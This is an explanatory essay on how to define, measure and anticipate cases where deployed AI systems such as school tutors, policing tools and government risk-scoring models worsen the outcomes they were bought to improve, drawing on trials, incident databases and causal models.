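# Anticipating when deployed AI systems will backfire on society

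## What a backfire is and how to tell it from other harms

A deployed AI system backfires when it worsens the outcome that its deployers wanted it to improve. "Deployed" means in ordinary use outside the laboratory, such as a tutor in schools, a triage tool in a hospital or a program that ranks job applicants. Organisations can usually state what they want the system to improve, such as test scores or waiting times. The idea of a backfire is older than AI. Economists have argued since the nineteenth century over whether more efficient machines increase total energy use, and public health researchers have found programmes that seem to have spread the behaviour they were meant to prevent. Most of the vocabulary for describing backfires comes from these two fields.

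The definition has three parts. The first is an intended outcome, a measurable result that the deployer said the system would improve, preferably in writing before deployment. The second is a counterfactual, which is what would have happened to that outcome without the deployment. The third is causation, meaning that the deployment made the outcome worse than the counterfactual.

In an invented example, a school district buys an AI tutor for its middle-school maths classes and expects it to raise scores on the year-end test by 6 points. There is some real evidence that AI tutors can help. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, ran a randomised trial with 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils who had help from LearnLM, a model that Google tuned for teaching, went on to solve 66.2 percent of new problems on later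 topics, against 60.7 percent for pupils with human tutors alone. In Deer Valley, Arizona, some 6,000 middle schoolers had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins, and those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored higher than similar pupils who used it less. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, points out that the keener pupils may simply have practised more and might have done as well without it. Evidence from American classrooms is still thin, so the district's forecast of 6 points has rather little support. The November edition of AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers that can support a causal conclusion, and only five of the newly added studies of AI for students took place in American schools.

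Suppose that after a year the district's average score has risen by 1 point. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the tutor backfired. If the average would have risen by 2.5 points without the tutor, then the tutor reduced the gain by 1.5 points and backfired, even though scores went up. Scores can also fall because the test got harder, even when the tutor made the drop smaller.

The University of Maryland came close to observing a counterfactual directly. Before the university offered its own AI study assistant to all 40,000 students, its provost asked the education researcher Jing Liu to test it. Barshay reports that in autumn 2025 Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 professors to add the assistant to their classes, while the other 15 taught the same courses without it. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found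 that among sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 36th percentile. Activity on the course website fell by 0.90 standard deviations. If the aim was better learning and grades measure it, this case meets all three parts of the definition.

The result is still less certain than it looks. Across all courses, the estimated loss was 0.29 standard deviations and only weakly significant (P < 0.10). Just 15 percent of the students in the study used the assistant, according to Palmer (2026) in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*. If those students accounted for the whole loss, their scores would have had to drop by more than a full standard deviation on average, which is hard to believe. So either chance inflated the estimate, or the assistant's arrival also affected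 students who never opened it, perhaps by changing how the classes ran. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, calls the study important but questions its headline conclusion, and the university has held off on a wider release. The low take-up is also a reason to define a backfire by the effects of deploying a system, not only the effects of using it, because a tool can change a classroom even when most students ignore it.

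### Failing to help, side effects and misuse

Many disappointing deployments are not backfires, and some have no measurable effect. At UMass Amherst, the economist Christian Rojas taught two sections of the same course, encouraging 29 students to use tools such as ChatGPT under guidance and barring 28 others from using AI. The first group reported more engagement and confidence, but Rojas and two colleagues found no measurable effect on exam scores or final grades. With 57 students, the study could easily have missed a modest gain or loss.

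A side effect is an unintended change in an outcome other than the one the system was meant to change. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes one of the first randomised trials of AI in real classrooms, in which researchers gave teachers an AI assistant for work such as lesson planning. The teachers saved time, but their students felt less motivated to learn. If the assistant's purpose was to save teachers' time, it worked, and the students' loss of motivation was a side effect.

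Misuse also differs from a backfire, because somebody uses the system for a purpose its deployer never had. A fraudster who used a talking tutor to imitate a teacher and ask parents for money would be misusing it, and the harm would not show whether the tutor teaches maths. Pupils who get the tutor to do their homework are a harder case. They break the rules, but what they fail to learn is still part of a backfire, because the district bought the tutor for them, they are using it on the task it was bought for, and the loss shows up in the scores the district hoped to raise. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* that AI tutoring works only if students use it to reason through their mistakes and not to avoid effort.

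### Other names and wider meanings

Definitions of "backfire" vary by field. *Persuasive Backfiring* (Stibe and Cugelman, 2016) includes side effects but excludes programmes that had no effect. In public health, *'Dark logic'* (Bonell, Jamal and colleagues, 2014) borrows the term "paradoxical effect" from pharmacology for an intervention that increases the harm it seeks to prevent, and calls harm to other outcomes a "harmful externality". Its main example is an English youth programme that aimed to reduce teenage pregnancy and appeared to increase it. Counting side effects makes backfires look more common, because it adds cases such as the teachers' assistant that dulled students' motivation. Here, "backfire" always has the narrow meaning, which excludes side effects.

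The economist Albert Hirschman (1988) made the same distinction in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, which sorts opponents' objections to political reforms into three kinds. The perversity objection is that a reform will produce the opposite of its aim, which is a backfire in the terms used above. The futility objection is that it will change nothing that matters, which is a failure to help. The jeopardy objection is that it will endanger some earlier achievement, which is a particularly grave side effect.

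Hirschman thought people claim perverse effects far more often than such effects occur. The claim is simple and striking, and it makes the analyst look perceptive. He thought side effects much more typically cancel only part of a policy's benefit. Compulsory seat belts, for example, may cause some accidents by making some drivers careless, but they are unlikely to increase total deaths. Hirschman also argued that policy-making is repetitive, so people notice when a policy starts to have perverse effects and correct it. This applies to AI only where someone can notice those effects. A district that gives every school the tutor on the same day and keeps no comparison group is much less likely to find out whether the tutor is backfiring.

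### The rebound ratio

Energy economists have a measure for offsets like the one in the seat-belt case, called the rebound effect. When a boiler becomes more efficient, heating becomes cheaper and the household turns it up, so part of the expected saving is lost. Stern (2020), in *How Large is the Economy-Wide Rebound Effect?*, defines the rebound effect as one minus the ratio of the actual saving to the potential saving, which is the saving if the whole efficiency gain went into lower energy use. A rebound of 30 percent means that 30 percent of the potential saving is lost. If the rebound exceeds 100 percent, total energy use rises. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that greater efficiency has this result, which economists now call Jevons' paradox or, as in a report by the UK Energy Research Centre, UKERC (2007), "backfire".

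The same arithmetic works for any deployment with a numerical goal:

rebound ratio = 1 − (actual gain ÷ expected gain)

The actual gain is measured against the counterfactual, not last year's result. For the district, which expected 6 points, a gain of 2 points gives 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, and a loss of 1.5 points gives 1 + 1.5/6, or 1.25.

| Effect of the tutor on scores | Rebound ratio | Reading |
|---|---|---|
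| +8 points | −0.33 | better than expected |
| +6 points | 0 | as expected |
| +2 points | 0.67 | helped, but fell short |
| 0 points | 1 | failed to help |
| −1.5 points | 1.25 | backfire |

Energy economists also have a name for the top row, "super-conservation", which means that energy use falls by more than the efficiency gain alone would produce.

The size of the ratio depends on the gain the vendor promised. Had the vendor promised 12 points, the same loss of 1.5 points would give a ratio of 1.13; had it promised 3, the ratio would be 1.5. An inflated forecast therefore makes a backfire look milder. It doesn't change whether the ratio exceeds 1, because that happens only when the actual effect is negative, whatever positive gain anyone expected. The ratio is therefore more reliable for identifying a backfire than for measuring its severity, and two ratios are comparable only if the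 forecasts behind them were equally realistic. Energy economists can at least calculate the potential saving from the engineering, whereas a school district usually has only a sales presentation and a few trials from elsewhere.

Measuring the actual effect is harder than defining the ratio. Stern reports that estimates of rebound across a whole economy still range from backfire to super-conservation, even though energy is easy to quantify and researchers have worked on the question for decades.

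### What can change the verdict

Two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a deployment backfired, partly because they have different intentions in mind. According to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, students of already weaker teachers in the trial of the teachers' assistant also scored lower on standardised final exams. Those lower scores are a backfire in the weaker teachers' classes if an administrator bought the assistant to improve teaching, but a side effect if the administrator bought it to save staff time. A common convention is to judge intention from the standpoint of the people who design and carry out the intervention, and Stratil, Biallas and colleagues (2024) also follow it in *Development of an overarching framework*.

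A drawback of the convention is that deployers can choose an easy target. The rule of thumb in the field is that only about 5 percent of pupils use a product as directed, but about half the pupils in Deer Valley solved two or more problems a week with Goblins. A district that had named engagement as its intended outcome could have claimed success even if test scores fell. The fall would then count as a side effect, but it would harm pupils just as much under that label, and side effects can easily do more damage than backfires.

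The result can also depend on when it is measured. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), an earlier edition of the Stanford review, found that AI tools improve students' work while the students have access to them, but that the effects are mixed once the students work alone. The district's pupils might do 4 points better on November exercises with the tutor open, and 1.5 points worse in May on a test without it. Both results could be correct, but the May result is the one that counts because the contract named the year-end test. Effects do not necessarily worsen with time. Energy economists usually expect rebound to grow in the long run, but Stern cites work by Karen Turner suggesting that it can shrink, because suppliers respond to weaker demand by investing less.

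Whether a system backfired can also depend on whom we count. Suppose two thirds of the district's pupils gain 4 points and the remaining third lose 2. The average gain is 2 points and the ratio is 0.67, which is a disappointment. For the third who lost ground, the ratio is 1.33, which is a backfire. This is a real possibility, since Liu and colleagues estimated larger losses among students who were the first in their family to attend university. But anyone who splits the data into enough groups will find one that did worse by chance, so a claim about a subgroup is much stronger if someone named the subgroup beforehand.

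Counting the effects on society as a whole can also change the judgement of whether a system backfired. If the district paid for the tutor by closing a maths club that also took children from neighbouring towns, its own pupils could gain overall while the region lost. Energy economists meet the same problem when they move from one household to a whole economy. Stern describes estimates of the direct rebound among users as modest, while some recent studies of entire economies put the total rebound at around 100 percent. A claim of backfire is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the outcome, the date and the population.

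### The question since Merton

In *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons why purposeful action so often has results that nobody anticipated: ignorance; error, including the habit of repeating what worked before; immediate interests that crowd out later ones; basic values that require an action whatever its results; and predictions that change the behaviour they describe. The first three could all affect the district's purchase of the tutor. Nobody knows how pupils will use it, the staff assume that it will work as it did in someone else's trial, and the money has to be spent before the budget year ends. Merton declined to give any blanket verdict on planning, including that it is hopeless.

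Better foresight could reduce at least the ignorance and the error, and there are five main approaches to it. The district could study what happened to comparable deployments. It could reason from causes, working out step by step how teachers and pupils might respond. It could write scenarios of how the school year might unfold, or ask experts for their probabilities through a structured procedure. Or it could start with a few schools and measure the results. People who prefer different approaches tend to disagree about how well anyone has predicted backfires so far, how to weigh a mild and common backfire against a rare and catastrophic one, and how much evidence it takes to claim that a deployment will backfire or already has.

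## The case for studying past deployments

Studying past deployments can reveal causes of failure that planners would not have thought of. Stibe and Cugelman give the example of Beat Bullying, a 2004 English campaign that issued wristbands for children to wear. The wristbands quickly sold out, and bullies began to pick on children who had them, partly because the wristbands had become scarce. Few planners would have predicted this, but anyone who now wants to hand out something visible and scarce can check for the same problem.

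Deployed AI has produced similar surprises. In 2016 Chicago's police department began using ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts officers. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, cites a 2024 evaluation which found that the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. Officers then set out more slowly for emergency calls from the public, arrived later and were less likely to make an arrest. Every alert took up officers' time whether or not it was correct, so a test of how well ShotSpotter recognises gunshots would not have revealed the problem.

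### Turning an incident into evidence

Researchers who want to learn from such accounts choose a set of cases, record the stated intention in each, estimate what would have happened without the deployment, trace the steps from deployment to harm, and label the cause. They then judge whether that cause could operate in a new deployment. Few studies do all of this, and they differ most in how they choose their cases.

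Stibe and Cugelman's study is the early model for this kind of study. They asked people in their academic, professional and personal networks for examples of attempts to change behaviour that had gone wrong. Of the 47 responses, they kept the 30 that showed an unintended negative outcome and sorted the causes into 12 categories. One category, "mistailoring", includes a questionnaire that told students how their drinking compared with the average. It encouraged heavy drinkers to cut down, but implied to light drinkers that they could drink more.

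One of the study's two matrices sorts outcomes by whether the designer intended them and whether they were good or bad for the audience, and the other sorts the 12 categories by likelihood and severity. The likelihoods are the weakest part, because 30 volunteered examples can't show how often anything happens. The categories are more useful, since each describes a cause a planner can look for.

*AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) draws on 774 cases, of which 261 are cases of harm, 64 are widely used applications such as Siri, and 449 are case studies from industry. Including systems that people use without trouble is an improvement over studying only failures, because a feature that is equally common among successes and failures probably doesn't explain the failures. The team left out deliberate misuse and looked for mismatches between the performance a developer can realistically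 expect and the performance the task requires. For example, speech recognition of moderate quality is good enough for voicemail but not for court transcripts, where exact wording matters.

The team used these cases to create seven matrices that plot risk factors against one another, so that developers can see whether an idea falls in a high-risk area before they build anything. They tried the approach on six case studies, which suggests that it can describe known failures but is not evidence that it can identify failures in advance.

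### Intention and counterfactual

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) give the most explicit rule for recording intentions in *Whose Risks Count?*, although their aim was to find out whether US-listed companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI later caused. They gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases and analysed the 1,901 for which a company had filed reports both before and after the incident. Language models did most of the coding, and their labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents.

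The study requires coders to state in one clause how the provider presents the system's purpose, then decide whether the harm came from that use or from misuse. Harm from errors, bias or poor design counts as within the intended purpose. Coders may choose "unclear" only when the records do not show how anyone used the system. They may not copy the purpose given in the databases, because in cases of misuse that entry often describes what the misuser wanted.

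This rule separates misuse from everything else, but it doesn't separate backfires from side effects, since both can come from the intended use. It is also based on the provider's purpose, which may differ from the deployer's. Slower responses to emergency calls are a side effect if ShotSpotter's purpose is to detect gunfire, but a backfire if Chicago bought it to get officers to emergencies faster. So not all of the 1,901 incidents are backfires, and the coding doesn't show how many are.

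Incident reports rarely include a counterfactual, so the most useful cases often come from formal evaluations. One of Stibe and Cugelman's examples is a system that tracked patients' eyes as they read medical documents. It treated a long gaze as a sign of difficulty and offered help. Patients with low health literacy read slowly, so the system kept interrupting them, and they understood less than a control group. This case meets the strict definition because the system worsened the comprehension it was meant to improve, and the control group shows what would have happened without it.

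### Tracing and labelling the cause

Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's researchers trace the "chain of harm", the series of events between a system's deployment and the resulting harm. They count something as AI harm only if it is directly linked to the system's behaviour. Hoffmann applied this approach to more than 200 incidents and identified six mechanisms of harm. Harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems are intentional. Backfires come from the three unintentional mechanisms, which are AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm", in which a working system does damage because of the setting it enters.

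Identifying the mechanism matters because each one needs a different remedy. ShotSpotter is a case of integration harm, and better software would not necessarily have helped. In a British case, oversight failed. A testing company used voice recognition to look for people who had taken English tests for visa applicants, and the software flagged 97 percent of recordings as suspicious. The human reviewers should have taken that figure as a warning, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas as a result. In a random sample of 200 incidents, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. But an incident can have several mechanisms, and the sample represents only the incidents in the database.

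### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands is one of the best-documented cases of harm involving a government's risk-scoring system, so it is a good test of this method's limits. The Dutch state helps working parents pay for childcare. From 2013, the tax authority's benefits office used a model to give applications a risk score, and staff checked the riskiest ones by hand. The finance ministry's data protection assessment, the *Gegevensbeschermingseffectbeoordeling*, describes the process as targeted intervention on benefits that people have applied for, and lists profiling and scoring among its features. The process was presumably meant to reduce wrong payments.

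The Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice*, the English version of a parliamentary inquiry's report, describes the tax office's "all or nothing" approach to repayment. Parents who could not account for a small part of their childcare costs had to pay back the entire benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, turned against this approach in October 2019. Thousands of families were affected between 2004 and 2019, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

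Some parents were also more likely than others to face an investigation. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reports that the data protection regulator found the tax authority had used dual nationality as a criterion for extra fraud checks. The regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance minister €2.75 million in its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021). Its chairman described the affair as unlawful processing "with an algorithm", according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

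The fine is far smaller than the cost of putting things right. The Dutch government expects the whole recovery operation to cost no more than €11.6 billion, according to official answers published by the senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). It has budgeted €11.3 billion and aims to finish by the end of 2027. The *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) lists the operation's aims as recognising the injustice, compensating parents for mistakes and damage, and helping families to move on.

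Whether the scoring model backfired is much less clear than whether the government did harm, because it depends on the model's purpose. If the purpose was to stop money going to people who weren't entitled to it, the model may have succeeded, since staff who check risky applications will probably find some real errors. The ruin of innocent families would then be an exceptionally grave side effect. If the purpose was instead to pay every family the right amount, each benefit wrongly stopped or reclaimed was a failure at that task, and enough of these failures would make the model a backfire.

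It is hard to establish what would have happened without the model. The harm began years before the model existed, and the "all or nothing" rule would also have applied to families whom officials selected by other means, so the model can't have caused the whole scandal. Its contribution is the difference between the families that staff investigated with the scores and those they would have investigated without them. Researchers were still studying how staff had used the scores long after the cabinet fell, as in PwC's *Onderzoek gebruik risicoscores van het risicoclassificatiemodel* (2023).

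The case for calling it a backfire is stronger if the government wanted to save money. Suppose, for illustration, that the model prevented €600 million of wrong payments over its lifetime. It would still have lost the state money if it was responsible for more than about 5 percent of the harm for which the government is now paying €11.6 billion. That seems quite possible, but nobody has shown it, so for now the scandal is better classed as a grave side effect of a harsh anti-fraud policy in which the model played a part.

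### Two American comparisons

A fraud-detection system in Michigan harmed people much more directly, because the software itself made the accusations. According to *Turning Lemons into Reflux*, a collection of AI failures from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, the system wrongly accused 40,000 residents of fraud and had an error rate as high as 93 percent. It could not read some older records, so it often declared people fraudulent without all the information it needed, and no human supervisor corrected it for more than a year. Staff using the old procedure would have had to be wrong more than nine times in ten to match the system at its worst. If the state wanted accurate findings of fraud, this is a more convincing example of a backfire than the Dutch case.

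MITRE also describes an algorithm for allocating healthcare services in the United States that offered more care to white patients than to equally sick Black patients. It had learned from spending data, and American healthcare spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients' needs looked smaller. If the goal was to get extra care to the people who needed it most, the system may have helped patients on average while making access worse for Black patients, which would be a backfire for a subgroup. The comparison between equally sick patients shows that the algorithm was unfair, but to confirm that it backfired, we would need to know how many Black patients would have received the extra care without it, since doctors' own choices could have been just as unequal.

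### Applying old cases to new systems

A cause found in one deployment matters to a new one only if the conditions that let it operate are present in both. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built RiskLens, a software tool, to help judge this. The user describes a new product, and the tool ranks 2,034 past incidents by their relevance to it. The original version compares the wording of the descriptions and eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the scale of operation.

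RiskLens matched a digital wallet that stores receipts with an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A simpler method that only compared wording matched the wallet with a dispute about how Adobe had trained an image generator. A chatbot and a wallet are very different products, but a leak of private data would harm the users of both.

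A language model that compared the two methods rated RiskLens's choice higher in 212 of 246 pairs. Tang and colleagues had trained RiskLens on relevance ratings from the same model, which weakens this evidence, although a human rater agreed with the model on 86 percent of 50 sampled pairs. In a separate study, 21 people with experience of AI rated their own risk assessments more highly after using the tool. The study had no control group, and an hour or two of thinking about risk might have had the same effect. Neither test shows whether the recommended incidents resemble harms that later occurred.

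The participants' reasoning is still useful. One pointed out that an incident about missing consent has little bearing on a company that already obtains informed consent. Tang and colleagues conclude that users should ask what circumstances made the old failure possible, whether they exist in the new setting, and what would prevent a similar result. A deployer can ask these questions without any software.

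Past cases can also suggest harms that have not happened yet. Aliman, Kester and Yampolskiy (2020), in *Transdisciplinary AI Observatory*, propose looking for "downward counterfactuals", plausible ways a past event could have turned out worse. They credit the idea to Gordon Woo, who applied it to hazards such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. In a downward counterfactual the deployment still takes place, unlike in the counterfactual used to define a backfire.

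In their procedure, the researchers first classify recorded incidents by whether the cause was deliberate and whether it arose before or after deployment, then group similar incidents. For each incident, they try, within a time limit, to think of a plausible version that would have passed a chosen threshold of harm. They keep the groups in which they succeed. In their demonstration, they set the threshold at loss of life and kept 8 of 15 groups.

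Aliman and colleagues dropped algorithmic bias, among other groups. A school district worried about an AI maths tutor would need a much lower threshold, because lost learning is rarely lethal. The researchers stress that the method cannot predict the future, and that threats may appear that no past case would suggest.

### What the records leave out

The main objection to relying on incident records is that they are incomplete in ways that matter, as the people who compile them openly acknowledge. The AI Incident Database, which Hoffmann used, depends on journalism and so overrepresents attention-grabbing events. Hoffmann suspects that it underrepresents integration harm. Hoffmann also gives examples of harms that never appear as incidents, including the effect on education of relying too much on AI.

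Deployers disclose few incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies had reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents in their filings. Academic researchers also have reasons to keep quiet. Stibe and Cugelman note that people who admit their project backfired risk embarrassment and possibly the loss of their funding or job, and they suspect this makes the published literature too positive.

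The records also don't include the total number of deployments, which is needed to calculate how often systems backfire. Suppose a database contained ten cases of AI tutors that lowered test scores. The base rate would be at least 20 percent if 50 schools had bought such tutors, but only at least 0.2 percent if 5,000 had. The true rate could be far higher because most backfires might have gone unnoticed. More incident reports alone would not solve this; researchers would also need a count of deployments and a way to find unreported failures.

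This objection is particularly serious for backfires, because the people they harm may be unable to tell. Unlike a man wrongly arrested after a faulty face match, a pupil who learned less with an AI tutor than she would have without it has no way of knowing that something went wrong, and neither does a journalist.

Defenders of case studies can reply that they want to learn what causes failures, not how often failures happen. One well-documented case is enough to show that something can cause a failure, however many other cases are missing. The eye-tracking system would be a useful warning even if every similar system had worked perfectly. This reply seems right but incomplete, because a biased set of cases also gives a biased list of causes, which will include the causes of dramatic failures but often miss those of quiet ones.

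Researchers can reduce the bias by taking cases from trials and evaluations as well as from the news, and by including deployments that worked. Hoffmann proposes making incident reporting mandatory. That should reveal more malfunctions, but it would reveal few quiet backfires, since a deployer that never set up a comparison group would have nothing to report.

Rapid changes in the technology may also make old cases less relevant. In RiskLens, the share of new products classed as autonomous agents rose from 1 percent between May 2023 and October 2024 to 18 percent between November 2024 and June 2026. We can learn little from incidents in the earlier period about how such agents malfunction, but we may still learn how organisations misuse scores or ignore warnings, because those failures depend less on the software. Hoffmann finds that the risk of harm has so far been only weakly related to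 the system's capability, and that many incidents involved tools built for a single task.

A record of past failures also has to change what people do. Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reports the Dutch data protection regulator's warning that "very little has changed" since the inquiry into the benefits scandal. If a case that brought down a government had so little effect on other agencies in the same country, a database entry is unlikely to do more by itself.

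### What the school district could learn

The district has already said it wants a gain of 6 points on the year-end maths test. The closest past case with a measured counterfactual is the University of Maryland's trial, in which access to an AI study assistant lowered grades. That result is a good reason to worry, but nobody has established why the grades fell, so the district has to look for causes in less similar cases.

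The eye-tracking system suggests one possible cause of harm. If the tutor offers a hint whenever a pupil pauses for 20 seconds, it will interrupt slow readers and pupils still learning English most often. They might then learn less than they would working alone. Whether this cause applies to the tutor depends on what triggers the hints, which the vendor should be able to explain. If hints appear only when pupils ask for them, the district can rule it out.

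The ShotSpotter case suggests that the tutor's alerts could also take up too much of a teacher's time. Many teachers would welcome an alert when a pupil is stuck, but if each of 30 pupils triggers one in a 45-minute lesson, the teacher will get one every 90 seconds on average. A teacher who responds to all of them will have little time for pupils who raise their hands. The district could count the alerts in a few trial lessons before it signs a contract. It could also ask whether the tutor shows pupils the class average, because pupils above it might put in less effort, much as the drinking questionnaire made light drinkers feel free to drink more.

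The Dutch case shows the need to examine both a system's output and the rules for acting on it. Wrongly judging that a pupil is behind does little damage if the pupil is only given a few extra exercises, but it could do a great deal if the school automatically moves the pupil to a lower set for the rest of the year.

The district can also ask how the Maryland result might have been worse. The assistant was optional there, and few students used it. A district that requires every pupil to use its tutor could see a larger loss if the harm came from use, but wider use might make little difference if the harm came from changes in how the classes ran.

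These checks take little effort, and each could lead the district to change the product or the contract. But they don't show how likely the tutor is to backfire. To estimate that, the district would need to know how many similar schools have bought a tutor and how many of those schools ended up with lower scores than they would have had without one. The incident databases record neither number.

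## The case for reasoning from causes

A school district that can't find out how often AI tutors have backfired can still work out how its own tutor might. People who favour reasoning from causes argue that harmful deployments look different on the surface but share a few causes, which a planner can look for before launch. The approach needs no track record, so it suits new products. It also points to something the deployer can change, which a base rate doesn't.

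### Five causes that recur

The most familiar cause of backfire in AI is over-reliance. A system does a task well most of the time, so people check its work less and practise the task less themselves. When the system fails, they miss mistakes they would once have caught. Researchers have looked for this loss of skill especially among doctors. Whether the deployment backfires depends on how often the system fails and how much worse people have become at handling the failures.

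People also take more risks when they feel protected. Stratil and colleagues give the example of rapid Covid-19 tests, which may have made people less careful about keeping their distance. Similarly, if a company's AI email filter blocked 60 percent of scam messages, employees might come to trust whatever reached their inbox, which would cancel some of the benefit. But the company would lose more money than it did without the filter only if employees fell for the remaining scams at more than 2.5 times the earlier rate.

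People start gaming a score when it decides something they care about. They learn what raises it, and some find ways to raise it without improving what it is supposed to measure. In a classic story, a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed cobras. Job applicants can do something similar once they know which phrases a ranking program rewards. If they all use the phrases, the ranking merely stops being useful to the employer. The program backfires if the applicants who are best at raising their scores are worse at the job than the people a recruiter would have picked.

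A system's decisions can also shape the data that later trains it. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but last year the police recorded 110 offences in one and 90 in the other. A program trained on those records sends extra patrols to the first neighbourhood. With more officers there to see offences, the police record more of them, so the next year's data shows a wider gap and the program sends even more patrols. This backfires once the extra patrols prevent less crime than they would have in the second neighbourhood. The loop can occur only if the system's decisions determine which outcomes people record, and checking a random sample of the cases it passes over would reveal the error.

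The fifth cause is cheaper use. A system that makes something cheaper can increase total use so much that it cancels the saving.

Several of these causes follow a pattern that specialists in system dynamics, the study of feedback in organisations and economies, call "fixes that fail". A fix reduces a problem quickly, but a slower side effect brings the problem back. Suppose each hint from a tutor saves a pupil ten minutes today but causes confusion next term. Hints help overall if the pupil loses six minutes to that confusion, but backfire if the pupil loses 12. The first month's figures look equally good in both cases because the confusion comes later. The usual warning sign is a problem that keeps returning after somebody has fixed it.

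### When the advice is wrong

Over-reliance is hard to study because relying on a good system is sensible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by arranging for the advice to be wrong. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as which vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always invented an answer. In all but the first experiment, participants saw wrong answers that the model had given earlier.

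Participants could decline to answer any question. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 percent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6 percent. When no money depended on the answers, people without AI got 27.5 percent of the questions right and people with it got 9.2 percent, even though they answered more of them. The bad advice must therefore have replaced some correct answers as well as some admissions of ignorance. Confidence rose from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that measured it.

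When participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, they asked the AI less often and got 14 to 17 percent right with it, still well below the 27 to 33 percent that people got right without it. So the over-reliance is partly a matter of effort, and a deployer can reduce it, but small incentives don't eliminate it.

These experiments measure what happens when an AI is wrong, but a deployer also needs to know how often it is wrong. Suppose people would get 90 percent of the questions right whenever the AI's advice was right. Access to the AI would then lower their overall accuracy only if its advice was right less than about 23 percent of the time. Few products are that inaccurate across all their uses, but many are on some type of question. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested stronger models, including GPT-5.5, the models often answered the other film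 questions correctly, but all of them failed on the question about the vehicle.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI that is usually right can also make people's judgments less accurate if they treat it as an independent second opinion when it has seen much of the same evidence they have. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Kong, Lyu and colleagues work out exactly when it does harm in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026).

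In the model, a worker must choose between two answers that are equally likely beforehand. The evidence consists of cues, each of which points towards the right answer on average but contains independent random error. The worker and the AI each have some of these cues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the worker already has. Each side adds up its cues into a score, the log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the evidence favours one answer and negative if it favours the other. Each side's capability, τ, is proportional to its number of cues. Someone with capability τ who decides alone is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

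A worker who ignores the overlap adds β times the AI's score to her own and goes with the sign of the total. The number β is her trust in the AI, and β = 1 means that she gives its score full weight. If τH is her capability and τA is the AI's, her accuracy with the AI is Φ(r), where

r = (τH + βτA) ÷ √(2(τH + β²τA + 2βλτA))

The last term under the root is the penalty for double-counting. Errors in shared cues appear in both scores, so they add up when independent errors would partly cancel. Adding the AI lowers accuracy if r is less than √(τH/2), the value for the worker alone. Squaring both sides and cancelling gives the condition

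τA < τH × (β + 2λ − 2) ÷ β

The right-hand side is positive only if λ is greater than 1 − β/2. At full trust, this means the worker must already have more than half of the AI's evidence.

Suppose a radiologist has 100 cues about a scan and a capability of 1, and is right 76.0 percent of the time on her own. She trusts the AI fully and already has 90 percent of its cues. By the formula, the AI makes her less accurate if it has fewer than 80 cues.

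| The AI's cues | Shared with the radiologist | AI alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 58.8% | 75.4% |
| 30 | 27 | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 80 | 72 | 73.6% | 76.0% |
| 100 | 90 | 76.0% | 76.6% |

With the 30-cue AI she is right 75.1 percent of the time, about 0.9 points less than without it. If she had allowed for the overlap, she would have been right 76.1 percent of the time. The table also shows that a better AI can do more damage than a worse one, since her accuracy falls when the AI uses 30 cues instead of 10.

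The losses are small, though. At full trust, a radiologist of this ability can't lose more than about 1.3 points, even if she already has all the AI's cues. And because λ can't exceed 1, the condition can hold only if the AI is less capable than the person it advises. If an AI that outperforms its users makes them worse, the cause would therefore have to be something other than double-counting, such as lost skill.

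Kong and colleagues also compared the model with data from ChatBench, an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with help from GPT-4o or a small Llama model. Accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent with AI help. The workers gave the AI only about 0.285 of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. At that level of trust, the overlap between the workers' evidence and the AI's would have to exceed 86 percent before a weak AI could do harm. The estimated overlap was 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama, so this deployment was far from backfiring. The data also ruled out the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely. A radiologist and an AI that study the same image may share far more evidence than a crowdworker and a chatbot do, but their overlap would have to be measured.

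### Why a rebound is not yet a backfire

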